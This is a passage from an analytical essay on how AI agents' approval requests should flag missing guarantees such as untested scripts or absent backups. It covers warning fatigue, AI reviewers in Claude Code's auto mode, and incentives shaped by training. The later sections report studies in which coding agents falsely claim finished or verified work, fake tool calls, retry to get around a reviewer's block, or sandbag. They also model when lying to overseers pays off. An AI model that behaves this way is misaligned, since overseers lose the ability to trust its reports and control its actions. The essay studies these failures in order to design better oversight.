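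The effect can also weaken between the click and the action. ideas42's *Enabling Healthy Choices* (2022) describes a trial in which New York City employees received either a standard email about flu shots or one with a pointed choice. The pointed version doubled clicks on the registration link but raised vaccinations at workplace clinics by only 5%.

It is reasonable to push people towards getting flu shots, because most people benefit from them. But pointed wording in an approval request discourages overseers from approving good scripts as well as bad ones, and how much harm this does depends on the overseer's other options.

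In the earlier invented example of 1,000 database scripts, 400 had never run on a copy, and 80 of those were harmful. Suppose the overseer holds back half of the 400 when given a plain choice and 90% when given a pointed one, and can't tell harmful scripts from sound ones in either case. The overseer then either refuses the held-back scripts or sends them for a test that catches 90% of the harmful ones and passes every sound one.

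| Wording | Scripts held back | Result if they go for a test | Result if the overseer refuses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 200 | 44 harmful scripts run, 0 sound ones blocked | 40 harmful scripts run, 160 sound ones blocked |
| Pointed | 360 | About 15 harmful scripts run, 0 sound ones blocked | 8 harmful scripts run, 288 sound ones blocked |

Pushing the overseer towards a test stops about 29 more harmful scripts but requires 160 more tests. Pushing towards refusal stops 32 more harmful scripts but also blocks 128 more sound ones. Pointed wording is therefore much easier to justify when the request has a "Run the test first" button.

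An approval request should also present the options fairly. Keller and colleagues attached losses only to refusing the shot. A request could state the downside of each option, as in "Run now: nobody has tested this script, and it may merge the wrong customers" and "Test first: takes about ten minutes".

### Laws against silent waivers

Several laws stop sellers from removing a buyer's protection without saying so. They differ mainly in how much the buyer has to do.

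| Rule | If nobody says anything | What removes the protection |
|---|---|---|
| US sales law | Goods from a regular dealer must be fit for ordinary use | Noticeable wording such as "as is" |
| Uninsured-motorist cover, in many US states | The policy includes the cover | A written rejection by the customer |
| EU Directive 2019/770 on digital products | The product must meet normal standards | A specific warning, which the customer separately accepts |

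Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, a written disclaimer generally has to be conspicuous, meaning that a reasonable person ought to have noticed it. The buyer doesn't have to sign anything, and the seller doesn't have to show that this particular buyer saw it.

Since 1985, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required used-car dealers to display a form called the Buyers Guide on each used car. In most states, the dealer must tick either "As is – no dealer warranty" or "Dealer warranty". Dealers therefore can't stay silent about warranties, so the form closely resembles the no-guarantee notice. But the box covers only who pays for repairs, not the car's condition. An earlier version of the rule would also have made dealers disclose major defects they knew about. Congress blocked that version in 1982, and the FTC left the requirement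 out of the rule that took effect.

Uninsured-motorist cover pays for injuries caused by a driver who has no insurance. Where the law requires customers to reject this cover in writing and the insurer can't produce a valid rejection, courts commonly treat the policy as including it. Insurers therefore have a strong reason to collect signatures, though not necessarily to explain what customers are signing.

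The EU directive, which covers products such as apps and online services, comes closest to a well-designed notice because it requires a specific warning. If an app falls short of normal standards, for example because it will get no security updates, the seller must tell the customer about that particular shortfall before the sale. The customer must then accept it separately from the rest of the contract, for example by ticking a box for it. Agreeing to general terms that mention the shortfall is not enough.

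In March 2022, the European Commission proposed a rule even closer to a no-guarantee notice. Sellers of goods that use energy, such as washing machines, would have had to tell buyers when the manufacturer had provided no information about a durability guarantee longer than two years. Such a notice would not quite mean that there was no guarantee, since a manufacturer might offer one and fail to tell the seller. In the schema for approval requests, the matching reason would be "no_record".

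The EU dropped this requirement from the final law, Directive 2024/825, which has applied since September 2026. Shops must now display a standard label when a manufacturer offers a free durability guarantee of more than two years that covers the whole product, along with a general reminder of buyers' legal rights, which is required in every case. A washing machine without the extra guarantee has no label, so buyers again have to work out what the missing label means.

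If a dealer says nothing, these laws can give the buyer a warranty. A harness can't create a backup by treating a silent agent as having made one, so it can only refuse to run the script or get someone to make the backup first.

There seems to be no published experiment on whether these rules change buyers' decisions. The nearest evidence is discouraging. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen followed visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. But it is easier to get people to read one sentence about one defect than a long agreement.

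### What a signature proves

Florida's law on uninsured-motorist cover shows that a signature may have little to do with understanding. If a customer signs the approved rejection form, the law conclusively presumes an "informed, knowing rejection". The form must carry a warning in bold type, which may inform some people, but a customer can't overturn the presumption by showing that they misunderstood what they were giving up.

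Medical research offers better evidence of what people understand after signing. In 2001, Steven Joffe and colleagues surveyed 207 adults who had joined cancer trials. Most considered themselves well informed, and 90% were satisfied with the consent process. Yet 70% didn't recognise that the treatment was unproven, and 63% didn't recognise that taking part might carry extra risk. These patients had signed consent forms and usually discussed the trial with a doctor, so they had received far more explanation than an overseer gets before ticking a box.

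A signature could still make people more careful if they expect to answer for the decision. In a 1999 review of research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People must know before they make up their minds that they will have to justify themselves, and they must not know which answer the audience wants. It also helps if the audience cares about how they decided and not just the result. A tick box that appears after the manager has clicked "approve" meets none of these conditions. Asking for a one-line reason that a colleague sometimes reviews might do better, but this is untested for approval requests.

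Without such conditions, a waiver may do little except shift the blame to the person who signs it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A manager who ticks "I accept that this script is untested" could end up in this position, especially if the only alternative was to abandon the job. The company that built the harness could then cite the tick as evidence that the manager had accepted the risk.

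Researchers could test whether a waiver informs overseers by asking them, a few minutes after they approve an action, which protections the action lacked. If those who ticked a box remember no more than those who only saw a notice, the box isn't informing them and only provides evidence for a later dispute.

### Accepting a risk for other people

A driver who gives up the right to sue pays a lower premium and bears much of the loss if there is an accident. A manager who waives a test of a script saves ten minutes, but the loss may fall on two customers called J. Smith whose records the script merges. The customers didn't agree to that risk and gain nothing from it, so even a fully informed waiver by the manager doesn't justify it in the way a driver's own choice might.

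In the insurance examples, one person's choice can also affect others. A signed rejection in Florida applies to everyone the policy covers, which can include the customer's family. Herbers notes that where drivers can choose a limited right to sue, the choice typically applies to every vehicle in the household.

Required choice can also influence professionals who make decisions for others. Penn Medicine's *A little nudge may provide a big boost to flu vaccination rates* describes clinics whose software told staff when a patient was due for a flu shot and prompted them to accept or decline the order. Vaccinations rose by six percent compared with clinics without the prompt. Unlike a patient, who can still refuse the injection, a customer in the database never hears about the script. Decisions made for other people may also depend on things that have nothing to do with those people. According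 to Penn Medicine's *Active Choice to Increase Flu Vaccination Throughout the Day*, vaccination rates at 11 of its clinics fell from 44% at 8 am to 32% at 4 pm. Different kinds of patients may come at different times, but tired or hurried staff are another likely cause.

A procedure used by US federal agencies fits the overseer's position better than any consumer waiver. Before an agency puts a computer system into use, a senior official must explicitly accept the remaining security risk, including the risk to people outside the agency. The official must have the authority to accept that risk and is accountable for doing so. In the database example, the request to go ahead without a backup should therefore go to the database owner, not to whichever manager asked for the merge.

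An AI overseer can't lose its job or face a lawsuit, so a tick from it adds nothing to its decision to approve. The people who allowed it to approve such actions remain responsible, and a company that wants somebody to accept the risk has to ask a person.

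## What happens when the notice appears on every request?

A manager who approves one database script a month may read "Not tested on a copy" carefully. But Zhong and colleagues describe coding agent users who turn on automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. If nearly all those prompts carried a no-guarantee notice, people might stop reading it, and even those who read it every time might learn almost nothing from it.

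### Approvals in Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would stop asking most users to approve individual actions. Instead, in what the company calls auto mode, an AI model now reviews the actions and blocks the ones it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks.

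A high approval rate is compatible with careful oversight, since a perfect overseer would approve 98% of requests if 2% were harmful. Users' settings are better evidence of carelessness. At some point, 62% of users had either bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode evaluated the same commands.

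| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

Anthropic was defending a product change, and its experiment has several weaknesses. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a real database. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so the approval gap is unknown. It also doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt's position was random. If it wasn't, the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster. The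 experiment also didn't test no-guarantee notices. Even so, a careful developer could do several times better than 13.6% and still miss far more than auto mode did.

A similar drift shows up in real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had written for public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals, but the study had no direct measure of its quality.

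Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to keep people alert. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more prompts.

### How people stop seeing a warning

Psychologists call it habituation when a response weakens as a stimulus repeats. This can happen without a decision to ignore the stimulus. On one common account, the brain compares each new warning with its memory of earlier ones and gives it less attention when they match.

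In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured how attention to security warnings declined over five days. Each day, fifteen people spent about half an hour in a brain scanner with an eye tracker, viewing pictures of 40 warnings four times each. As the warnings repeated, activity in the brain's visual areas fell. The number of points people's eyes rested on per picture also fell, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

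Half of the warnings kept changing their appearance. They gained a symbol or a red background, wobbled, or grew larger. Attention to these fell more slowly.

To find out whether behaviour changed too, the researchers ran a three-week experiment with 102 students, who installed and ranked apps on their own phones. Each student saw about five permission warnings a day. Roughly a third included a permission that the researchers had told students never to accept, such as "Sell your web-browsing data".

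| Warning | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same appearance every time | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

So five warnings a day were enough to cause a large decline, and changing their appearance prevented about two-thirds of it. But no student suffered harm from a risky app, so some may have concluded that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues point out that this was true of both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them. The experiment also measured only how people treated risky apps. A wobbling warning may have put them off safe apps as well.

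People can become habituated to a warning they have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 people sort pictures of Batman online and dismiss a routine notice after each one. Some participants met a browser security warning after the first picture and others after the fifteenth. For the warning that most resembled the routine notice, the paper's statistical model puts the share who clicked through at about 25% after one picture and 46% after fifteen. The study detected no rise for two messages that looked quite different from the notice. Tiredness doesn't explain the result, because people who saw an unexpected picture of a yellow duck took about as long to react after 15 pictures as after one.

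A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), confirmed the effect in two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It also found that warnings resist the effect better if they look different from routine notices or require a different kind of response. A request to run an untested script on live data should therefore look different from a request to list some files, but a notice that appears on nearly every request can't set the two apart.

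### The arithmetic of a common notice

Changing a notice's appearance can win back attention, but it can't make the notice more informative. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests (2%) are harmful and 950 carry a no-guarantee notice. Even if all 20 harmful requests carry it, only 2.1% of the requests with the notice are harmful. If just 100 requests carry the notice, including all 20 harmful ones, that share is 20%.

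Bayes' rule gives the general limit:

P(harm | notice) = P(notice | harm) × P(harm) ÷ P(notice) ≤ P(harm) ÷ P(notice)

The inequality holds because P(notice | harm) can't exceed 1. A notice on 95% of requests can therefore multiply the estimated risk by at most 1.05, while a notice on 10% can multiply it by up to 10.

The table shows the best case, in which every harmful request carries the notice. An overseer who refuses every request with the notice then has an unsafe approval rate of zero, so the approval gap equals the legitimate approval rate.

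| Requests with the notice, out of 1,000 | Chance of harm, given the notice | Approval gap if the overseer refuses them all |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | 2.1% | 5 points |
| 500 | 4.0% | 51 points |
| 100 | 20.0% | 92 points |
| 20 | 100.0% | 100 points |

Real notices will do worse. If 100 requests carry the notice but only 10 of the 20 harmful ones are among them, the chance of harm is 10% for requests with the notice and 1.1% for those without it.

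Listing several guarantees quickly makes notices common. If each of the four guarantees is missing from half of all requests, independently of the others, 94% of requests carry at least one notice (1 − 0.5⁴). If each is missing from only 10%, 34% do. The weakest-input rule raises these percentages further.

When notices are this common, the rare guarantee gives the overseer more information. In the top row of the table, none of the 50 requests without a notice is harmful. The overseer could safely approve those, but would still have no way to choose among the other 950.

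### California's warnings and the case against disclosure

California has had this problem for decades with Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires businesses to warn people about harmful exposure to any chemical on a list that now has more than 900 entries. A business that omits a required warning can be sued by a private citizen and fined up to $2,500 a day, whereas an unnecessary warning costs almost nothing. Businesses therefore put up warnings to be safe, including in car parks and hotels. According to Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law*, some critics argue that there are too many warnings and that they do little to change individual behaviour. A company that builds a harness might similarly add notices to protect itself.

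Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors, argue far more broadly in their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know* that laws requiring disclosure have failed in nearly every field. They conclude that "if disclosure could work, it would be working by now," as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015).

Ben-Shahar and Schneider give several reasons why mandated disclosure fails in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015). One disclosure can contain more than a person can absorb. Even short disclosures add up, and each competes with all the others a person meets. People also misread information in so many ways that a design meant to correct one bias can trigger another. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think people do better with intermediaries who digest the information and give advice, which they can do without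 disclosure laws.

The strongest objection to no-guarantee notices is that they accumulate. A short, clear line like "Not tested on a copy" doesn't overload anyone by itself. But four such lines on each of 200 requests a day add up to 800 lines, and the designer of any one line can easily overlook the rest.

In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Bubb, another law professor, replies that the failures don't justify a presumption against all disclosure, and that researchers should test which disclosures work. That is fair, since the earlier experiments found large differences between wordings. But most of those experiments showed people a label only once or a few times, so a wording that worked best in them could still fail by its five-hundredth appearance.

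Another reply, The Regulatory Review's *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (2015), accepts that disclosure mostly fails but blames weak regulation. It argues that disclosure is no substitute for rules that protect consumers, and that firms use disclosure to take advantage of consumers. By this reasoning, a company shouldn't treat the notice "No backup exists" as an alternative to requiring a backup of the customer database.

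Proposition 65 warnings may work even when shoppers ignore them. Silent Spring researchers interviewed people at 32 large manufacturers and retailers. The Spokesman-Review reports that 78% said the law had prompted them to change ingredients, to avoid both the label and lawsuits. More than 60% said the changes also applied to products sold outside California, according to The New Lede's *Postcard from California* (2025).

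Measurements of chemicals in people's bodies also suggest that listing reduces exposure. Scientific American describes a study of 37 chemicals, 26 of them listed under Proposition 65, in blood and urine samples from Californians and other Americans. Exposure fell across the country after chemicals were listed, according to Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S. following listing under California law*. Other regulations or news about the chemicals could have contributed, and payments from Proposition 65 enforcement cases funded part of the study.

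The company that runs the harness is in a similar position to these manufacturers. If "No backup exists" appears on 900 of 1,000 requests, the company learns that it should switch on automatic backups, even if no overseer reads the notice. So the company has good reason to record every missing guarantee, but much less reason to show every one to the overseer.

### A model of limited attention

Asking a person about more actions could make a system less safe if each question uses up attention needed for later ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this trade-off using 125 actions of coding agents, 83 of which Turan judged risky enough to need approval or a block. An AI scores each action's risk, and actions above a threshold go to a simulated reviewer.

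This reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further request:

chance of catching it = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × requests beyond capacity)

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th request and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions the AI should send to the reviewer.

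| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As Turan says, these results follow directly from the assumption that the reviewer tires, so they aren't evidence about people. They also seem to greatly overestimate human reviewers, since Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share at the start of a session (17%) than Turan's reviewer does when exhausted (20%). The mix of actions is unusual too, with two-thirds of them risky.

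A rough calculation with Anthropic's figures shows when fewer prompts would help. Suppose a person catches 17% of harmful commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the next 50. If one harmful command is equally likely to appear anywhere among the 100, the person has an 11% chance of catching it. A filter that removes half the prompts helps only if it still shows the person the harmful command at least 65% of the time (11 ÷ 17). Even a perfect filter would raise the catch rate only to 17%, so fewer prompts aren't enough unless people also read them more carefully.

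### Hiding notices that don't matter

One way to make notices rarer is to show them only where somebody could have obtained the guarantee. The schema's "not applicable" value allows this for actions that only read data. Auto mode already makes a similar distinction by not sending actions such as reading and searching files to the AI reviewer, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

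In the example of 1,000 requests, suppose 850 of the 950 notices concern harmless actions of this kind. Hiding those 850 notices leaves 100, and the chance that an action with a notice is harmful rises from 2.1% to 20%.

But "obtainable" is a dangerous test if designers apply it literally. Nobody can guarantee that an email can be unsent, so a literal rule would hide the notice on an action that is certainly irreversible. The harness should hide the notice only when there is nothing for the guarantee to protect, because the overseer needs to know when protection is impossible.

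Hiding notices also brings back blanks. A short line such as "Read-only: nothing to undo" would avoid the ambiguity without looking like a warning.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with a single command, but it doesn't show that they spot more dangers. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and asking for a better plan takes little effort.

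Grouping actions into plans makes each decision more important. If 2% of actions are harmful, independently of one another, a plan with ten actions has an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful action (1 − 0.98¹⁰), which is high enough to deserve a careful look.

However, if 10% of actions carry a notice, 65% of ten-step plans contain at least one. The warning "This plan includes untested steps" would then appear on most plans. Even if the notices covered every harmful action, plans with this warning would have a 28% chance of harm, compared with 18% for all plans. "Step 7 merges customer records on the live database, and nobody has tested it" is more useful, because the overseer can ask for a test of that step without rejecting the rest.

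Some guarantees also can't be checked at the planning stage. When the manager approves a plan to merge duplicates, the agent may not have written the script yet, so there is nothing to test. The manager can judge from the plan whether the merge is within the task, but the harness still has to check the test and the backup just before the script runs.

### Letting software act on the notice

Software doesn't start ignoring a notice because it appears often, so a rule or an AI reviewer can check the field on every request. Such a checker is close to the intermediary that Ben-Shahar and Schneider prefer. In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode's reviewer on real actions by its own staff's agents. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

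If those rates held for 10,000 requests of which 200 were harmful, the AI reviewer would block 166 harmful requests and 39 safe ones. A person who looked only at the blocked requests would see 205, about four in five of them harmful, but would not see the 34 harmful requests that the AI reviewer let through. A person who looked at all 10,000 and did as well as Anthropic's testers would stop only 27 harmful ones. The comparison is rough, because 52 cases is a small sample and the rates come from different sets of actions.

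In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had authorised the action. For example, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A field reading "Authorisation not verified" is aimed at this mistake, though nobody has published a test of whether it would help.

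The harness would have to supply the field. Auto mode's reviewer doesn't see the agent's own messages, because Anthropic didn't want the agent to talk it into a bad decision, so the reviewer wouldn't see a notice written in them. When a command could discard unsaved changes to code, Anthropic now directly shows the reviewer the current state of the files, which helps it judge what the command would destroy.

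A harness shouldn't base its rules on the overseer's past clicks. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, so it doesn't show that the user wants the system to make the same choice in future. If a manager has approved 50 untested scripts without reading the notices, a harness that learns from those approvals will approve the next one automatically.

Auto mode is now the built-in starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. But Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Merging records in the live customer database is such a change, and the manager is more likely to notice "No backup exists" if they haven't already seen many other prompts that day.

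## What does the duty to declare do to the agent?

If writing "not tested" leads to refusals, an agent can get more requests approved by leaving it out. Training that rewards approved requests will strengthen whatever gets them approved, whether or not that includes telling the truth about a missing test.

### Four responses to a required line

Suppose nobody has tested the script that merges duplicate customers, and the harness relies on the agent to fill in the line about testing.

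| Response | What the agent does | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Do the missing check | Runs the script on a copy and reports the result | A tested script, or an early failure |
| Drop the action | Leaves the duplicates alone | No harm, but no merge either |
| Declare "no guarantee" on everything | Writes "not tested" on every request, even for tested scripts | A notice that carries no information |
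| Claim a guarantee falsely | Writes "tested" | A false assurance |

Dropping the merge is sometimes right, but an agent that avoids everything it can't vouch for isn't much use. An agent might also try to get the script run without approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of what agents do right after an AI reviewer blocks an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

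### When honesty pays

Suppose the overseer approves 90% of requests marked "tested" and 60% of those marked "not tested", and somebody catches 5% of false guarantees. Let V be the value of one approval to the agent and P the penalty for a false guarantee that is caught.

average reward for an honest notice = 0.6 × V

average reward for a false guarantee = 0.9 × V − 0.05 × P

Honesty pays when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the approvals lost by admitting the weakness:

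0.05 × P > (0.9 − 0.6) × V, so P > 6 × V

The penalty must therefore be more than six times the value of one approval if the agent keeps the approval and someone finds the lie later. If the harness catches the lie before the overseer decides, the agent loses the approval too, and a penalty of 5.1 times that value is enough.

A notice that strongly influences the overseer needs stronger enforcement. In Hu's experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash approved 100% of risky actions marked verified and 6% of those marked unverified, so an agent would gain far more there from a false "verified" than in the example above.

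| False guarantees caught | Penalty needed if approval falls from 90% to 60% | Penalty needed if approval falls from 100% to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 approvals | 18.8 approvals |
| 20% | 1.5 approvals | 4.7 approvals |
| 50% | 0.6 approvals | 1.9 approvals |
| 100% | 0.3 approvals | 0.9 approvals |

Making tests easier to run helps only if lying about them is penalized. In the earlier invented example, 20% of untested scripts are harmful and a late test catches 90% of those, so 82% of scripts pass. If a failed script earns nothing, an agent that always tests gets an average of 0.74 approvals (0.82 × 0.9), minus the effort of testing, measured in approvals. That beats the 0.6 for an honest notice if the effort is worth less than about 0.14 approvals. But without a penalty, a false "tested" earns 0.9, which is more than real testing would earn even if it took no effort, because some scripts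 fail real tests. If testing takes no effort, the penalty needed to remove the gain from lying falls from 6 approvals to about 3.2.

A very large penalty causes a different problem. Honest agents make mistakes, for example when a test log belongs to a slightly older version of the script. If q is the chance that the guarantee is true, and the penalty also applies to honest mistakes, claiming it pays only when:

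0.9 × V − (1 − q) × 0.05 × P > 0.6 × V

With a penalty of 12 approvals, the agent should claim the guarantee if it is more than 50% likely to be true. With a penalty of 60 approvals, the threshold is 90%, and with 600 it is 99%. So heavy penalties push agents towards writing "no guarantee" on everything. Catching more false claims is better than punishing a few severely.

For an AI agent, the penalty is a loss of reward during training. The inequality describes which behaviour training would strengthen, so the agent doesn't have to calculate anything. Because the penalty applies during training, a company using a finished model can't make the model honest just by announcing a larger one.

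### What coding agents report about their own work

Coding agents often write a report when they finish a task. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 such reports from real sessions against the records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%).

One of their cases resembles the one with the customer database. A user reported that tables were missing, and the agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's code threw away every database instruction because each block of instructions began with a comment. The agent did change the code, but nothing in its records showed that the change worked.

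Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated the agent's success. Sorting out a disputed report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of agent time. The sample excludes wrong or unsupported claims that users didn't notice.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a duty to declare. The researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to state how they had scoped the review. They then checked the tool records to see which files each agent had opened, counting a file if even one distinctive line from it appeared. Even by this standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%).

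| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All 12 models | 774 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

A rule against silence directly affects only the cases in the fourth column. If every agent that didn't mention the gap had admitted it instead, 53% of incomplete reviews would still have been misleading. If those agents had all claimed a complete review, 80% of incomplete reviews would have contained an outright false claim. The rule could do the most good or the most harm with Grok-4.6, because it usually didn't mention the gap and seldom lied about it. The rule would change nothing for Opus 5, which was never silent about the gap.

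The false claims hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted the gap missed 77%, but their users at least knew the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers suspect that training is the cause. A grader who reads only the final report may score one that claims completeness higher than one that admits a gap, and training would then penalise the admission. OpenAI has attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading accounts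 of 94% of their incomplete reviews.

Newer models may do better. According to OpenAI, in coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, including by falsely reporting that it had verified something. When its search tool was broken, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. Smyth and colleagues didn't test Astra, but if the fourfold improvement carried over to their file reviews, Astra would still mislead in about 24% of the incomplete ones.

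Rates from different tests can differ widely, though. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest code summaries, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the file reviews, Fable 5 misled in 75% of its incomplete runs. A single honesty rate for a model therefore means little without a description of the task.

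Progress on honesty isn't steady either. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models and more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false. This matters for approval requests because a company that wants its agent's requests approved may give the agent such instructions.

Much of the wider evidence is limited by how the agents' work was judged. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reviews research on AI agents that run scientific experiments, including a finding that coding agents produced invented or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected. It points out that such findings rest almost entirely on expert review or a single AI judge's verdict. The tool records that Smyth and colleagues used are firmer evidence of which files an agent opened, although an AI judge still decided what the agent had claimed.

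Better detection would reduce the penalty needed to make honesty the agent's better option. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. It scored 93% on a measure that counts both missed falsehoods and false alarms, about 13 points more than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. If a detector caught 90% of false guarantees, a penalty worth a third of an approval would be enough in the first example.

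Detection fails if the agent can alter the evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR in which agents expected a scorer to inspect their records. The agents had clearly faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The test log and the list of backups must therefore be kept somewhere the agent can't write. If the harness fills in the field from such records, a false entry by the agent has no effect.

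### Rewarding the admission separately

A developer can remove the penalty for admitting a failure instead of raising the penalty for lying. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model. After each answer, the model writes a separate report, called a confession, that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the answer.

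The right-hand side of the inequality becomes zero because an admission no longer loses anything. Any real chance of being caught then makes honesty the better option. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hard programming task where the model has a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating earns more reward on the task. But if the model has an even chance of getting away with a false confession, and a better than even chance that the judge will accept an honest one, the honest confession earns more of the confession reward. An honest admission is usually easy to support, since the model can point to how it cheated.

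OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled the judge. The same judge scored the confessions, but they still became more accurate during training, until the model reported nearly all of its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If it had misbehaved in 22% of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess one violation in five.

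Most of the missed confessions occurred because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake or because the instructions were ambiguous. An agent that wrongly believes it tested the database script would therefore write "tested" in both the request and the confession, and overseers could catch the error only by checking the log.

The follow-up found that confession training usually made the model say plainly that it had failed, where before it had said it was unsure. An exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), in which the model was told it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, it seemed less likely to confess properly in this test, mostly because it admitted giving wrong answers but not why. Barak and colleagues treat these as borderline cases, but the motive is surely what an overseer would most want to know.

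Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions also cover only the questions on the form. A judge can easily check an admission of failure, but checking a claim that everything is fine is as hard as checking the work itself. Models that better predict what a judge will miss may be able to lie more easily than these experiments suggest. OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

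An approval request can't fully separate admitting a missing guarantee from reward, because the notice is meant to influence the overseer's decision. Training could still separate them if a grader scored the four guarantee fields only against the logs and the task reward ignored whether the overseer approved. But if the task reward still depended on the script having run, refusals would teach the agent to hide missing tests. Nobody seems to have published a test of this arrangement for approval requests.

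### Nurses, company boards and food makers

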